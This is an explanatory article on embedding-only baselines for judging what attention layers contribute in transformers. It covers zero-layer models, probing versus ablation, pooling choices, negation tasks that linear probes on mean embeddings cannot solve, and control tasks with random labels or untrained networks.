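# Embedding-only baselines for interpreting attention layers

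## What an embedding-only baseline is

An embedding-only baseline measures how much of a task a neural network could do from the vectors it assigns to single words, before any word has influenced another. It is used in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Most large language models are transformers, which move information between the words of a text through an operation called attention. Suppose a researcher finds that the part of speech of every word can be predicted from the vectors halfway up a transformer. Most English words have one usual part of speech, so a lookup table keyed on the word alone would get a large majority of them right. If the vectors from before the first attention layer do almost as well as the ones from halfway up, the finding gives little reason to think that the attention layers in between helped by comparing each word with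 its neighbours.

The comparison is easy to misread because "do the embeddings suffice?" can mean three different things, and the answers can differ for the same model. Telling these meanings apart takes some knowledge of how a transformer is structured.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token in an embedding table, a learned matrix W_E with one vector for each vocabulary entry. In GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability work still relies on, the table has 50,257 vectors of 768 numbers each. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) uses the same configuration to rebuild the model from random weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a larger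 table, with 201,088 vectors of 2,880 numbers each.

The embedding table holds no information about a token's position in the text. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) explains that GPT-2 has a separate learned vector for each position and adds it to the token's vector. The sum is the model's state at layer 0. Many later models handle position differently. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) describes rotary position embeddings, which change the attention calculation so that the match between two tokens depends on the distance between them. The gpt-oss models use them too. Layer 0 of a model that relies on rotary embeddings therefore holds only the token, and removing attention from the model also removes position.

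From layer 0 onwards the model keeps one running vector for each position, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. Each layer takes its input from this sum and adds its output back. A standard decoder, the type of transformer that predicts the next token from the tokens up to that point, repeats a block of two layers many times, an attention layer and then a feed-forward layer, and ends with an output head. With x_i for the residual stream at position i, the whole calculation is:

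    attention:      x_i  ←  x_i + Σ_h Σ_(j≤i) a_ij^h · W_OV^h · x_j
    feed-forward:   x_i  ←  x_i + W_out · g(W_in · x_i)
    output head:    logits_i  =  W_U · x_i

(These follow the equations that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give for each part, and leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector at each position separately.)

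An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. For each head h, the weight a_ij^h sets how strongly position i draws on position j, and the matrix W_OV^h sets what the head carries over from position j and in what form. The model computes the weights anew for each text by comparing a "query" made from x_i with a "key" made from x_j. The feed-forward layer multiplies x_i by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function g to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The output head, also called the unembedding, turns the last vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

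Only the attention line involves another position, j. Everything else in the block works on one position at a time. If all attention outputs are zero, the last vector at position i depends only on the first vector at position i, however many feed-forward layers lie between them. The decoder's prediction then depends only on the current token and its position, or, in a rotary model, on the current token alone. The larger gpt-oss model has 116.83 billion parameters, with 114.71 billion in the feed-forward part and 0.96 billion, less than 1% of the total, in attention. Without attention, the model is equivalent to a lookup table with 201,088 rows, one for each token in its vocabulary.

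This argument holds only for a model that takes its answer from a single position. A sentiment classifier that averages all the token vectors before classifying still combines tokens after its attention layers are removed, as does a model that concatenates the vectors and applies one linear map. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, trained a forecasting model without attention in which the tokens, short stretches of past measurements, could still interact through the final linear head. Models like these can still use context without attention, so the baseline has to include the head's mixing of tokens as part of what the model can do with embeddings alone.

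The same logic applies to recurrent networks and state-space models, which carry a running summary from token to token instead of using attention. For these models, the embedding-only baseline uses the vectors from before the layer that updates the summary.

In a few recent designs, layer 0 does not hold everything that depends on the token alone. The model that *TokEval* (2026) uses to compare tokenizers has another learned vector for each token in alternating layers, which it adds inside the attention calculation. These "value embeddings" take up 197 million parameters, as many as the input embedding table. Removing attention from such a model also removes these vectors.

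### The zero-layer transformer

Remove every block and only the embedding table and the output head remain. Elhage and colleagues call this a zero-layer transformer and write it, ignoring position, as

    logits  =  W_U · W_E · t

where t is a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place of the current token. The product W_U W_E is a square table with one score for every ordered pair of tokens, and multiplying by t picks out the column for the current token. Since nothing else enters, the best the model can learn is how often each token follows the current one. These are bigram statistics, a bigram being a pair of neighbouring tokens.

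The model can only approximate this table. For a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's, the table has about 2.5 billion entries, and the model has to represent them using vectors of 768 numbers. Feed-forward layers between W_E and W_U would let the model fit the table more closely, but it still couldn't predict better than the exact table, because its only input would still be a single token.

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) counted tokens and bigrams in the Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia language models. They found that the entropy, the lowest average loss any predictor can reach, was 2.89 bits per byte for a predictor that uses only overall token frequencies and 2.04 for one that also uses the current token. A zero-layer model therefore cannot get below 2.04 on this text, however long it is trained.

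A toy model shows the limit on single prompts. Let the vectors have three numbers and let there be three possible next tokens, "Obama", "has" and "have". The embedding of "Barack" is (1, 0, 0) and that of "Impressionists" is (0, 1, 0). The output head scores "Obama" with the weights (5, 0, 0), "has" with (1, 2, 4) and "have" with (0, 4, 0). Multiplying out gives the logits, and softmax gives the probabilities in brackets:

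| Prompt | Vector at the output head | Obama | has | have |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barack | (1, 0, 0) | 5 (97.6%) | 1 (1.8%) | 0 (0.7%) |
| Reports about the Impressionists | (0, 1, 0) | 0 (1.6%) | 2 (11.7%) | 4 (86.7%) |
| A report about the Impressionists | (0, 1, 0) | 0 (1.6%) | 2 (11.7%) | 4 (86.7%) |
| A report about the Impressionists, with one attention head | (0, 1, 1) | 0 (0.2%) | 6 (87.9%) | 4 (11.9%) |

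The current token is enough to predict the next one after "Barack". Elhage and colleagues use "Barack" and "Obama" as an example of what the embedding and unembedding tend to store. The toy model is also right after "Reports about the Impressionists", but only because a plural noun usually comes before "have". The singular version, adapted from a prompt that Ferrando and colleagues use, ends in the same token, so the model has to give it the same probabilities, which are wrong for a singular subject. No values of W_E and W_U can make both predictions right, because any change that raises the probability of "has" for one prompt raises it equally for the other. In the last row, an attention head has copied the fact that the subject is singular from "report" into the third slot of the vector, which the embedding of "Impressionists" left empty.

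The middle rows also show how a baseline can make the embeddings look more capable than they are. If the test set had only plural subjects, the zero-layer model would get a perfect score on verb agreement.

The product W_U W_E also appears in full-size transformers. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so the logits of any transformer are a sum of contributions (ignoring layer normalisation). One of these comes from the "direct path", on which the embedding reaches the output head without passing through any layer. Elhage and colleagues warn that in larger models the direct path will not match the bigram table exactly, since other parts of the model take over some of the same predictions. GPT-2's architecture also makes a match harder, because its output head is the transpose of its embedding table. This makes W_U W_E symmetric, so the direct path alone, ignoring position and normalisation,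 gives "Barack" after "Obama" the same score as "Obama" after "Barack".

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, measured how far trained models depart from the bigram table. They kept the embeddings and output head, set the weights of all the layers in between to zero, and correlated each token's surprisal (its negative log probability) with its surprisal under true bigram statistics. The correlation was 0.305 for Pythia 160M, 0.628 for Pythia 1B and 0.680 for a retrained GPT-2 small. Adding a fitted linear map between the embeddings and output head raised it to 0.615, 0.936 and 0.921. So in two of the three models, the embeddings held most of the bigram information, but in a form the output head could not use directly. Whether embeddings suffice therefore depends partly on the method used to decode them.

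Intact models seem to form bigram predictions in their early layers. Chang and Bergen searched for the smallest set of internal weights that reproduces bigram predictions when all other internal weights are set to zero. In Pythia 1B, keeping 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings gave a correlation of 0.959 with bigram predictions, and the largest share of those weights was in the first feed-forward layer. That layer processes each token position separately. A jump in a measurement between layer 0 and layer 1 is therefore poor evidence that attention caused it, unless the experimenter has separated the effects of attention from those of the feed-forward layer.

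### Three questions in one

Someone who asks whether the embeddings suffice may want to know any of the following.

- Is the answer decodable from layer 0? To find out, a researcher trains a probe, usually a small linear classifier, to predict the answer from the frozen layer 0 vectors.
- Does the trained model rely on attention? An ablation answers this: the researcher removes or replaces the output of the attention layers in the finished model and measures how far performance falls.
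- Would the other components be sufficient without attention? Here the researcher has to train a model that never had attention and compare it with one that did.

The last two, zeroing attention in a trained model and training a model without it, can give very different results. When Kim and Kim zeroed attention in their finished forecasting model, its mean squared error rose by 14.4%. When they trained the same architecture without attention, its error was only 2.0% above that of the full model. The finished model therefore relied on attention, but the architecture could learn to forecast almost as well without it. A likely reason for the gap is that the remaining layers of the ablated model had learned to work on inputs that included attention's output, and retraining lets them adjust to its absence.

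A probe can't establish whether the model uses the information in its embeddings, or whether attention produced the information found in later layers. A probe may decode a word's part of speech perfectly from layer 0 even if the model works it out again from context or never uses it. A poor probe score at layer 0 followed by a good one later does not establish that attention caused the improvement, because there are also feed-forward layers in between.

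The performance drop from ablating attention does not by itself measure how much a model needs context. A position can attend to itself (the sum in the attention formula includes j = i), so an attention layer can also do work that involves no other token. In the fully trained Pythia 1B, 17.9% of the weights in Chang and Bergen's bigram subnetwork were in attention layers, although a bigram prediction depends only on the current token. Part of the drop may therefore come from losing this single-token processing.

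Papers use these terms differently. Chang and Bergen call a set of weights sufficient if it produces a behaviour in the trained model when the other internal weights are set to zero. Sufficiency in the sense of the list above is less strict, because it lets the remaining components learn the task from scratch. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), "embedding-only training" means training the embedding and the unembedding while the layers between them stay at their random starting values. Those frozen layers include attention, so tokens still interact, and success in that setting is not evidence that the task can be done without attention.

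## Choosing the baseline and a task that can tell the difference

Whether an answer is decodable from layer 0 depends on which layer 0 vectors the reader gets, how the researcher combines them, and the kind of reader. Changing any of these can move the score on a single task from chance to perfect. The task matters as much. If single words reveal the answer, the score is already at its ceiling at layer 0, so later layers cannot improve it.

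### What each baseline lets the reader see

In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained very small transformers on a task that shows how far the variants can differ. Each sequence has an opening marker, three names drawn from a set of six, and a closing marker. The third name repeats one of the first two, and the model has to predict the name that occurs only once. After "John Mary Mary" the answer is John, and after "John Mary John" it is Mary.

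Adhikari reports the result in the top row below. The other rows follow from the structure of the task, provided that no token's embedding is a weighted sum of the others. (The models had eight tokens and vectors of eight numbers, so this is possible.)

| Baseline | What it keeps | Three-name task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last token's embedding | The closing marker, identical in every sequence | 16.7% for each of the six names |
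| Mean of all embeddings, linear reader | Which tokens occur, and how often | Cannot get every sequence right |
| Mean of all embeddings, nonlinear reader | The same | Can get every sequence right |
| All embeddings concatenated, linear reader | Which token stands in which place | Can get every sequence right |

With concatenated embeddings, the reader can add one point to a name's score if the name appears in either of the first two places and subtract one if it appears in the third. The name that occurs once then scores one, and all the others score zero.

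A linear reader of the mean embedding can't always identify the token that occurs exactly once. The midpoint between the means for "A once, B twice" and "A once, C twice" is the mean for a sequence in which A, B and C occur equally often. A reader that scores A highest at both ends must also score A highest at the midpoint, because its scores are linear in the mean. But "B once, A twice" and "B once, C twice" have the same midpoint, and there B would have to score highest. A nonlinear reader can do the task because it can respond to a count of exactly one.

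Adhikari's model with one attention layer and two heads solved the task perfectly. Measured against the last-token baseline, attention accounts for the whole rise from 16.7% to 100%. That comparison is fair for a model that answers from the last position, but it doesn't show that the task needs attention, since concatenation also brings the three names together, and networks trained without attention can use this too. However, concatenation requires every text to have the same length, and twenty tokens from GPT-2 small make an input of 15,360 numbers, so a reader trained on a few hundred examples may fail simply because it has too little data.

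Position vectors add little to these baselines. If the model adds a position vector to each token embedding before the researcher takes the mean, the mean shifts by the same amount for all texts of the same length. It then carries information about the text's length but not its word order. Concatenating the embeddings already preserves word order, so position vectors aren't needed for that.

*PoolBench* (2026) defines 19 ways to turn the token vectors of a passage into one vector, and some of them use information beyond the embeddings. One weights each token by the attention it receives, so the pooled vector depends on attention even if the token vectors don't. Another keeps only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, so it relies on a part-of-speech tagger. Taking only the first token can instead provide too little information. If that token is a marker that opens every text, its vector at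 any given layer of a decoder is the same for all texts, because the token can't attend to anything after it.

The mean is a common choice. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), mean and max pooling behaved similarly across model families, while the last token could give unstable results in decoders. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) uses the mean at layer 0 as an explicit baseline for predicting brain activity. Layer 0 gave worse predictions than later layers when people had read sentences, but the gap was smaller for word clouds and pictures. For pictures, the baseline isn't really embedding-only, because layer 0 of a vision-language model already contains the output of a separate image encoder.

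### Words that span several tokens

Tokenizers split rarer words into pieces, so a study of words needs a rule for which piece represents the word. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) uses the last piece at every layer to decode a word's identity and inflection, because earlier work had found word-level meaning there. This makes sense for later layers, where attention may have added information from the earlier pieces, but at layer 0 the last piece's embedding represents only that piece.

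Suppose a tokenizer splits "waitresses" into "waitress" and "es". A baseline that uses only the last piece has to identify the word from "es", an ending shared by thousands of other words. One layer later, attention can copy "waitress" across, and the probe's score jumps. Attention caused that jump by reassembling the word, without using the rest of the sentence. For inflection, using the last piece can instead favor the baseline, since "es" alone is a good clue that the word is plural.

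Averaging the embeddings of a word's pieces makes the baseline fairer. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) and *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) both do this. The average still loses the order of the pieces, and a linear probe may not recognise the word from it. The safest option is to use only words that are single tokens in every model tested.

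If the task has to include words split into several tokens, a second comparison helps. *Where meaning lives* (2026) includes a baseline that runs each word through the whole model on its own, and Feng and colleagues ran a similar control. Above layer 0, this baseline is no longer embedding-only, because a word's pieces can attend to one another. Its gain from layer 0 to a later layer therefore reflects reassembling the pieces and processing the word alone. Any further gain from including the full sentence comes from context.

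### Why sufficiency depends on the reader

Suppose that no two tokens share an embedding. Anyone who has the embeddings in order can then look up the tokens, so the embeddings hold exactly as much information about any label as the text does. Every later layer is the result of a calculation on them. By the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, no calculation can add information about the label that its input lacked. With I(Y; X) for the mutual information between a label Y and some data X, meaning how much X reduces the uncertainty about Y on average:

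    I(Y; text)  =  I(Y; all of layer 0, in order)  ≥  I(Y; any later layer)

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) use this inequality in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* to show that the vectors of BERT, a transformer, contain no more information about syntax than the sentence itself. The two amounts are equal under an assumption they consider mild, that BERT never gives the same vector to two different words in context.

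An unlimited reader could contain a copy of the model's own layers, so it can get from the ordered embeddings whatever any reader can get from a later layer. With such a reader, a baseline on concatenated embeddings succeeds whenever the model does. Only pooling limits even this reader, because averaging the embeddings discards word order and keeping only the last token's embedding discards all the other words.

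Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we would learn about language rather than about the model from a perfect probe, and that researchers who want to measure information should always use the best-performing probe they can train. Hewitt and colleagues accept the mathematics but deny that probing should measure information in this sense. They point out that an encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text, yet the plain text is far more useful to anyone without the key. They want to measure how much a stated family of probes, such as linear ones, can extract. Pimentel and colleagues concede part of this when they call for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction", which they leave to others.

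Their own measurements show how far trained probes fall short of unlimited ones. They trained deep networks to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, from BERT and from static word vectors, which assign one fixed vector to each word. In six languages, BERT did the same as the static vectors or slightly worse. It could not do worse with an unlimited probe, and they attribute the result to finite training data. Part of speech is also a poor test of attention, because the static vector alone removes most of the uncertainty. For an English word, uncertainty about the part of speech was 3.61 bits with no input, 0.39 bits given the word's static vector and 0.23 bits given its BERT vector.

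For a claim about attention, the linear reader is usually more informative. Attention and feed-forward layers both begin by multiplying their input by a matrix, so they can directly pick up whatever a linear reader can find. With this choice, however, "the embeddings are not sufficient" means "not sufficient for a linear reader of this input". The researcher also has to use the same kind of reader at layer 0 and at every later layer.

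### A label that no single word gives away

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose that in a task that tests language understanding, no single feature of the input, such as the presence of a word, should change the probability of any label. Ordinary sentiment data doesn't meet this standard. Most film reviews that contain "amazing" are positive, so a classifier can do well by relying on that word alone, although a competent speaker knows that it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. Gardner and colleagues grant that the shortcut is useful to someone who only wants to sort reviews.

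Negation offers a way to meet the standard. In the sentences below, the label is the polarity of the adjective, flipped if "not" is present:

| Sentence | Label |
| --- | --- |
| The film was wonderful | positive |
| The film was terrible | negative |
| The film was not wonderful | negative |
| The film was not terrible | positive |

Every word in the four sentences occurs equally often with both labels. This is an exclusive-or pattern, so no linear classifier on averaged embeddings can label all four correctly.

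To prove it, let g, b and n be the embeddings of "wonderful", "terrible" and "not", and c the sum of the embeddings of "The film was". A linear reader multiplies the mean by a list of weights w, adds a constant k and answers "positive" if the result is above zero. Getting all four right would require

    without "not":   w·(c + g)/4 + k  >  0  >  w·(c + b)/4 + k
    with "not":      w·(c + n + b)/5 + k  >  0  >  w·(c + n + g)/5 + k

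Everything except the adjective cancels within each line. The line without "not" requires w·g > w·b, so "wonderful" must score above "terrible". The line with "not" requires w·b > w·g, which contradicts the first inequality whatever the embeddings are.

A linear reader can get at most three of the four right, or 75% on a balanced test set. A trained probe may score closer to 50%, because the plain and negated sentences pull its weights in opposite directions.

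The proof also covers feed-forward layers because it doesn't require g, b and n to be raw embeddings. They can be the outputs of any layers that process one position at a time. In a model with rotary position embeddings, a linear probe on the mean therefore can't score above 75% on this task at any depth unless attention has combined the words. This is a rare case in which a probing result can separate the contribution of attention from that of the feed-forward layers.

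With learned position vectors, a feed-forward layer could infer that "not" is present from the adjective's position, because "wonderful" is the fourth word in the plain sentence and the fifth in the negated one. A linear reader of concatenated embeddings could do the same by using opposite weights for the fourth and fifth places. Writing "was very wonderful" in the plain sentences prevents both by always putting the adjective in fifth place.

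A nonlinear probe can easily solve the task even at layer 0, because the four sentences have different mean embeddings and a small network can learn any labeling of four distinct points.

### Leung's experiment on Gemma 3

Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, compared plain and negated sentiment in Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. Leung averaged over the tokens of each prompt and trained a separate linear probe at layer 0 and after each of the model's 26 layers. The source is a blog post without peer review, and its datasets are small.

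The plain sentiment task had 144 training prompts and 48 held-out ones, all made by putting positive or negative adjectives into fixed templates. No adjective in the held-out prompts appeared in training. The probe still classified every held-out prompt correctly at layer 0, and its accuracy stayed at or near 100% through the rest of the model.

Leung's use of separate vocabularies stopped the probe from memorising words, as intended. But a model's embedding table gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, so "glorious" lies close to "wonderful" even if the probe has seen only one of them. The probe learns a direction that separates positive adjectives from negative ones, and new adjectives fall on the correct side of it. A vocabulary-disjoint split therefore shows that the probe generalises across words, but it can't show that the label depends on more than one word.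 *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports that the same regularity lets static word vectors predict the location of places and the emotion in short stories.

For negated sentiment Leung used 192 training prompts and 64 held-out ones:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.500 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.000 |

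With 64 prompts, guessing has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the curve's scores at layers 1 to 3 are hard to tell from chance. The 0.73 at layer 4 is probably a real improvement, but it is still below the 0.75 that a linear reader could reach without any interaction between words. Layer 5 is the first to exceed 0.75. Since Gemma 3 uses rotary embeddings, attention must have helped to combine "not" with the adjective by then, if the held-out prompts cover the four combinations equally.

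The curve can't show which heads are involved, or how much the feed-forward layers contributed after attention had combined information from the words. Leung describes 100% at layer 8 only as the point where this particular probe can read the label, which may not be where the model computes it.

### Shortcuts that survive a chance-level baseline

A score of 50% at layer 0 doesn't prove that a dataset is free of shortcuts. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrates this with a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The experimenters added a code word to each sentence so that the two words together identified the label but neither did alone. There were nine combinations of code words, three for each label. When these combinations made up the whole dataset, a classifier that saw only one sentence could not beat chance, but one that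 saw both could read off every label without understanding the sentences.

The negation task has the same weakness. A model could store "not wonderful" as a negative phrase and "not terrible" as a positive one, with no general way of handling negation. If the test prompts reuse pairs from training, the probe's score will look the same whether the model stored those phrases or can handle negation in general.

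Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations*, built tasks that are harder to solve through shortcuts. One task asks whether a given verb is negated in a sentence with two verbs and one negation, such as "the professor is not actually helping the student who is totally sleeping". Moving "not" to the other verb changes the answer but leaves the mean of the word vectors unchanged. No classifier that sees only the mean can solve this, however powerful, unless the choice of words correlates with the answer.

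One study used averaged word vectors with a nonlinear classifier to check whether the words alone, without their order, gave away the answers. This baseline scored 100% on detecting whether a given verb was in the sentence, but only 50.9% on negation and 51.3% on whether a given noun performed the action. Because the baseline was near chance on the last two tasks, the scores of models that process words in order were easier to interpret. Those models scored between 74.7% and 99.0% on negation, but no more than 63.7% on identifying who performed the action.

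Such a check is harder with naturally occurring text. *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (2016) tests whether a classifier can tell from a sentence embedding which of two words came first in a real sentence. Ettinger and colleagues note that averaged word vectors scored 70% on this task, although averaging discards word order. The classifier had presumably learned which words generally tend to come before others. On sentences that Ettinger and colleagues generated, the score fell to 55.0%.

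### A procedure for designing the task

1. Choose what will keep the answer out of the baseline. The label can depend on a combination of words, as in the negation task, or on a word other than the one whose vector the reader gets. Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, did the latter with five-word sentences like "The lawyer questioned the judge", predicting for instance from the vector of the verb whether the subject was animate. With this design the baseline must use the same word as the probe, because a mean over the sentence would include the subject.
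2. Generate the sentences from templates, using words that are single tokens in all the models. Keep the length and the position of the important words constant.
3. Make every word equally common with every label, and look for grammatical leaks. Klafka and Ettinger used past-tense verbs when the label was the number of the subject, since "questions" and "question" would have given it away.
4. Test the balance word by word. For a word that occurs n times, with a proportion p̂ of those under one label and p₀ expected by chance, Gardner and colleagues compute z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n). They set a stricter threshold when there are more words to test. For the 28,000 words in their main dataset it works out at a z of about 5. With two labels, a word that occurs 400 times and is positive in 60% of cases has a z of 4. If it keeps that proportion over 900 occurrences, z rises to 6, so collecting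 more data in the same way exposes the bias but does not remove it.
5. Hold out combinations as well as words. Ettinger and colleagues reserved certain noun–verb pairs for the test set, and for the negation task certain adverbs between "not" and the verb.
6. Write down which baselines ought to fail, then run them: the vector at the probed position, the mean with a linear and a nonlinear reader, and the concatenated embeddings if the length is fixed. A linear reader of the mean should fail on the negation task and a nonlinear one should not. If a baseline that ought to fail beats chance by more than sampling error, find the leak and rebuild the dataset before probing any later layer.

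## Probing the embeddings and every later layer

A probe's score at layer 0 is hard to interpret without scores from the same kind of probe at later layers. Researchers therefore train a probe at every layer and plot the scores as a curve, as Leung did for negated sentiment. These curves are easy to misread because a probe can score well at any layer by memorising words, and a later layer can score worse than the embeddings even though it holds information they lack.

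### The procedure

1. Freeze the model. The probe is the only thing the researcher trains, since a model that could adapt to the labels would simply learn the task.
2. Run the labelled texts through the model and store the vectors at layer 0 and after every block. (Papers on probing usually number the blocks as "layers", so layer 4 is the output of the fourth block.) It is better to store the vectors between each attention layer and the feed-forward layer after it as well. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which probes language models for cause and effect, writes this half-way state separately.

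3. Train a new probe of the same kind at each point, with the same training examples, the same regularisation and the same rule for turning tokens into one vector. Changing that rule part of the way up can create a jump by itself. In *Where meaning lives*, different ways of extracting the vectors changed the layer curves about as much as switching to a different model did.
4. Repeat every probe with random labels.
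5. Repeat the whole procedure on an untrained network with the same architecture.
6. Plot the three curves together and mark the level of chance.

The half-way readings show whether a label became readable after an attention layer or after a feed-forward layer, but not which of the two layers the label needed. Suppose an attention layer copies "not" to the position of "wonderful" and stores it as a separate feature. A linear probe at that position still can't read the flipped sentiment, because the label is an exclusive-or of the negation and the word's own sentiment. The probe's score jumps only after the feed-forward layer combines the two features, which it couldn't do if attention hadn't copied "not" to that position.

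### Random labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how accurate a probe can be by memorising words. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word from its vector and remember its tag. They define selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

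ELMo is a language model with a word embedding layer followed by two recurrent layers. On the first recurrent layer, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%. The larger probe gained only 0.1 points on the real tags but over 20 on the random ones, which a probe can only memorise, so its high score on the real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered the score on the random tags to 80.6% and barely changed the score on the real ones, at 97.2%. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not reliably help.

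At layer 0, the control can instead rule out the possibility that a low score only means the probe was too weak or had too little data. Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, ran the control at every depth of a 12-block model. They had trained the model on text generated from a grammar of English, so it could not use meaning as a clue to syntax. They then probed it on real sentences for the shape of the parse tree around each word. For the control, they gave every word one of three random labels instead.

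| Probe and task | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, parse tree | 0.606 | 0.760 | 0.803 | 0.799 |
| Linear, random labels | 0.758 | 0.677 | 0.608 | 0.608 |
| Small network, parse tree | 0.616 | 0.771 | 0.815 | 0.776 |
| Small network, random labels | 0.861 | 0.793 | 0.653 | 0.687 |

At layer 0 both probes learned arbitrary word labels better than they learned the parse tree. They could store a rule that depends on the word, so their poor parsing score suggests that the word doesn't determine the parse. By layer 6 the parsing score had risen and the score on arbitrary labels had fallen, so easier memorisation can't explain the improvement in parsing.

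Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks remove the ambiguity of language. In such a task, "love" would always be a noun or always a verb, so the ideal model is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) adds that the control score depends on the vectors as well as on the probe. The table shows this dependence, since the same kind of probe memorises less well in deeper layers. Both points count against using selectivity to rank layers by how much grammar they hold. They matter less for judging whether a probe at layer 0 could have learned a word-level rule.

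Some studies shuffle the labels across examples instead. This leaves nothing to learn, so it exposes leaks between the training and test data, but it doesn't measure how well a probe memorises words.

### Untrained networks

Layers with random weights also mix information between tokens. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's trained word embeddings through an untrained recurrent network, and a linear probe on the output tagged 96.3% of words with the correct part of speech. A probe on ELMo's second trained layer reached 96.6%. The control scores were further apart, at 75.7% for the random network and 65.2% for the trained layer. Word identity was harder to read from the trained layer, so its probe must have used something else to reach a similar accuracy. Comparing accuracy alone would miss this difference. The accuracy gap was larger for predicting which word each word depends on, where ELMo's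 two trained layers scored 89.7% and 84.5% and the random network scored 79.9%.

The most useful control for a claim about attention keeps the trained embeddings and randomises everything above them. The probing curves for the trained model and the control then start from the same layer 0, and any gap between them comes from what the later layers learned.

Other interpretability tools need the same check. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds a model's vectors from a wide hidden layer whose units, called latents, are mostly inactive at any one time. Researchers hope each latent stands for one concept. To test this at scale, they have a language model describe what activates a latent, then measure how well it can use the description to judge whether tokens marked as activating the latent are marked correctly.

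In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised copies of the same models. The automated interpretability scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped in the largest model, while the gap was clearer in the smaller ones. Scores dropped to near chance when each occurrence of a token received a fresh random vector at the input, so that no token had a consistent embedding.

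The embeddings are therefore a likely source of the high scores. A random transformer still passes on which token it received, and a latent that responds to a single token is easy to describe. The embeddings don't need to be trained, as long as each token always gets the same one, since one of the randomised versions had random embeddings too. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. The spread grew with depth in the trained models, while latents in the randomised ones stayed tied to one or a few tokens. So training did produce more abstract latents, but the usual score did not reflect this.

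Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language models intact and kept parts of the autoencoder frozen, or nearly frozen, at random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. An untrained transformer would not have revealed this problem, because the problem is in the autoencoder.

### What the shape of the curve supports

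A flat curve that starts high, like Leung's for plain sentiment, gives no reason to credit attention with the result. However, a later layer can also score the same as layer 0 if it loses some information about the word itself and gains equally useful information from the context.

A rising curve shows that some layer has made the label easier for this kind of probe to read. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) measured how well a linear probe could predict the pitch of speech in Google's Gemma 4 12B. R², the share of variance that the probe explains, was −0.02 at the embedding output and 0.93 at layer 4. The early layers may account for this rise, but attention is not necessarily responsible. The model takes in sound without a separate encoder, and pitch is not a linear function of a sound wave. Feed-forward layers might have extracted part of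 it from single frames.

Curves can also start well above chance and still rise. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) probed people's names for facts about them and scored the probe's ranking of possible answers, with 1 for a correct answer in first place, ½ for second place, and so on. The average score was 0.44 at layer 0 and 0.69 at the best layer, so the embeddings alone gave nearly two thirds of the best score. Names often span several tokens, so some of the rise may come from attention combining the tokens of a name.

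A falling curve shows that the label has become harder to decode with this probe. The model may have discarded the information, moved it to another position or stored it in a form that a linear probe misses. In the speech model, R² for pitch fell to 0.46 at layer 24 and 0.24 at layer 48.

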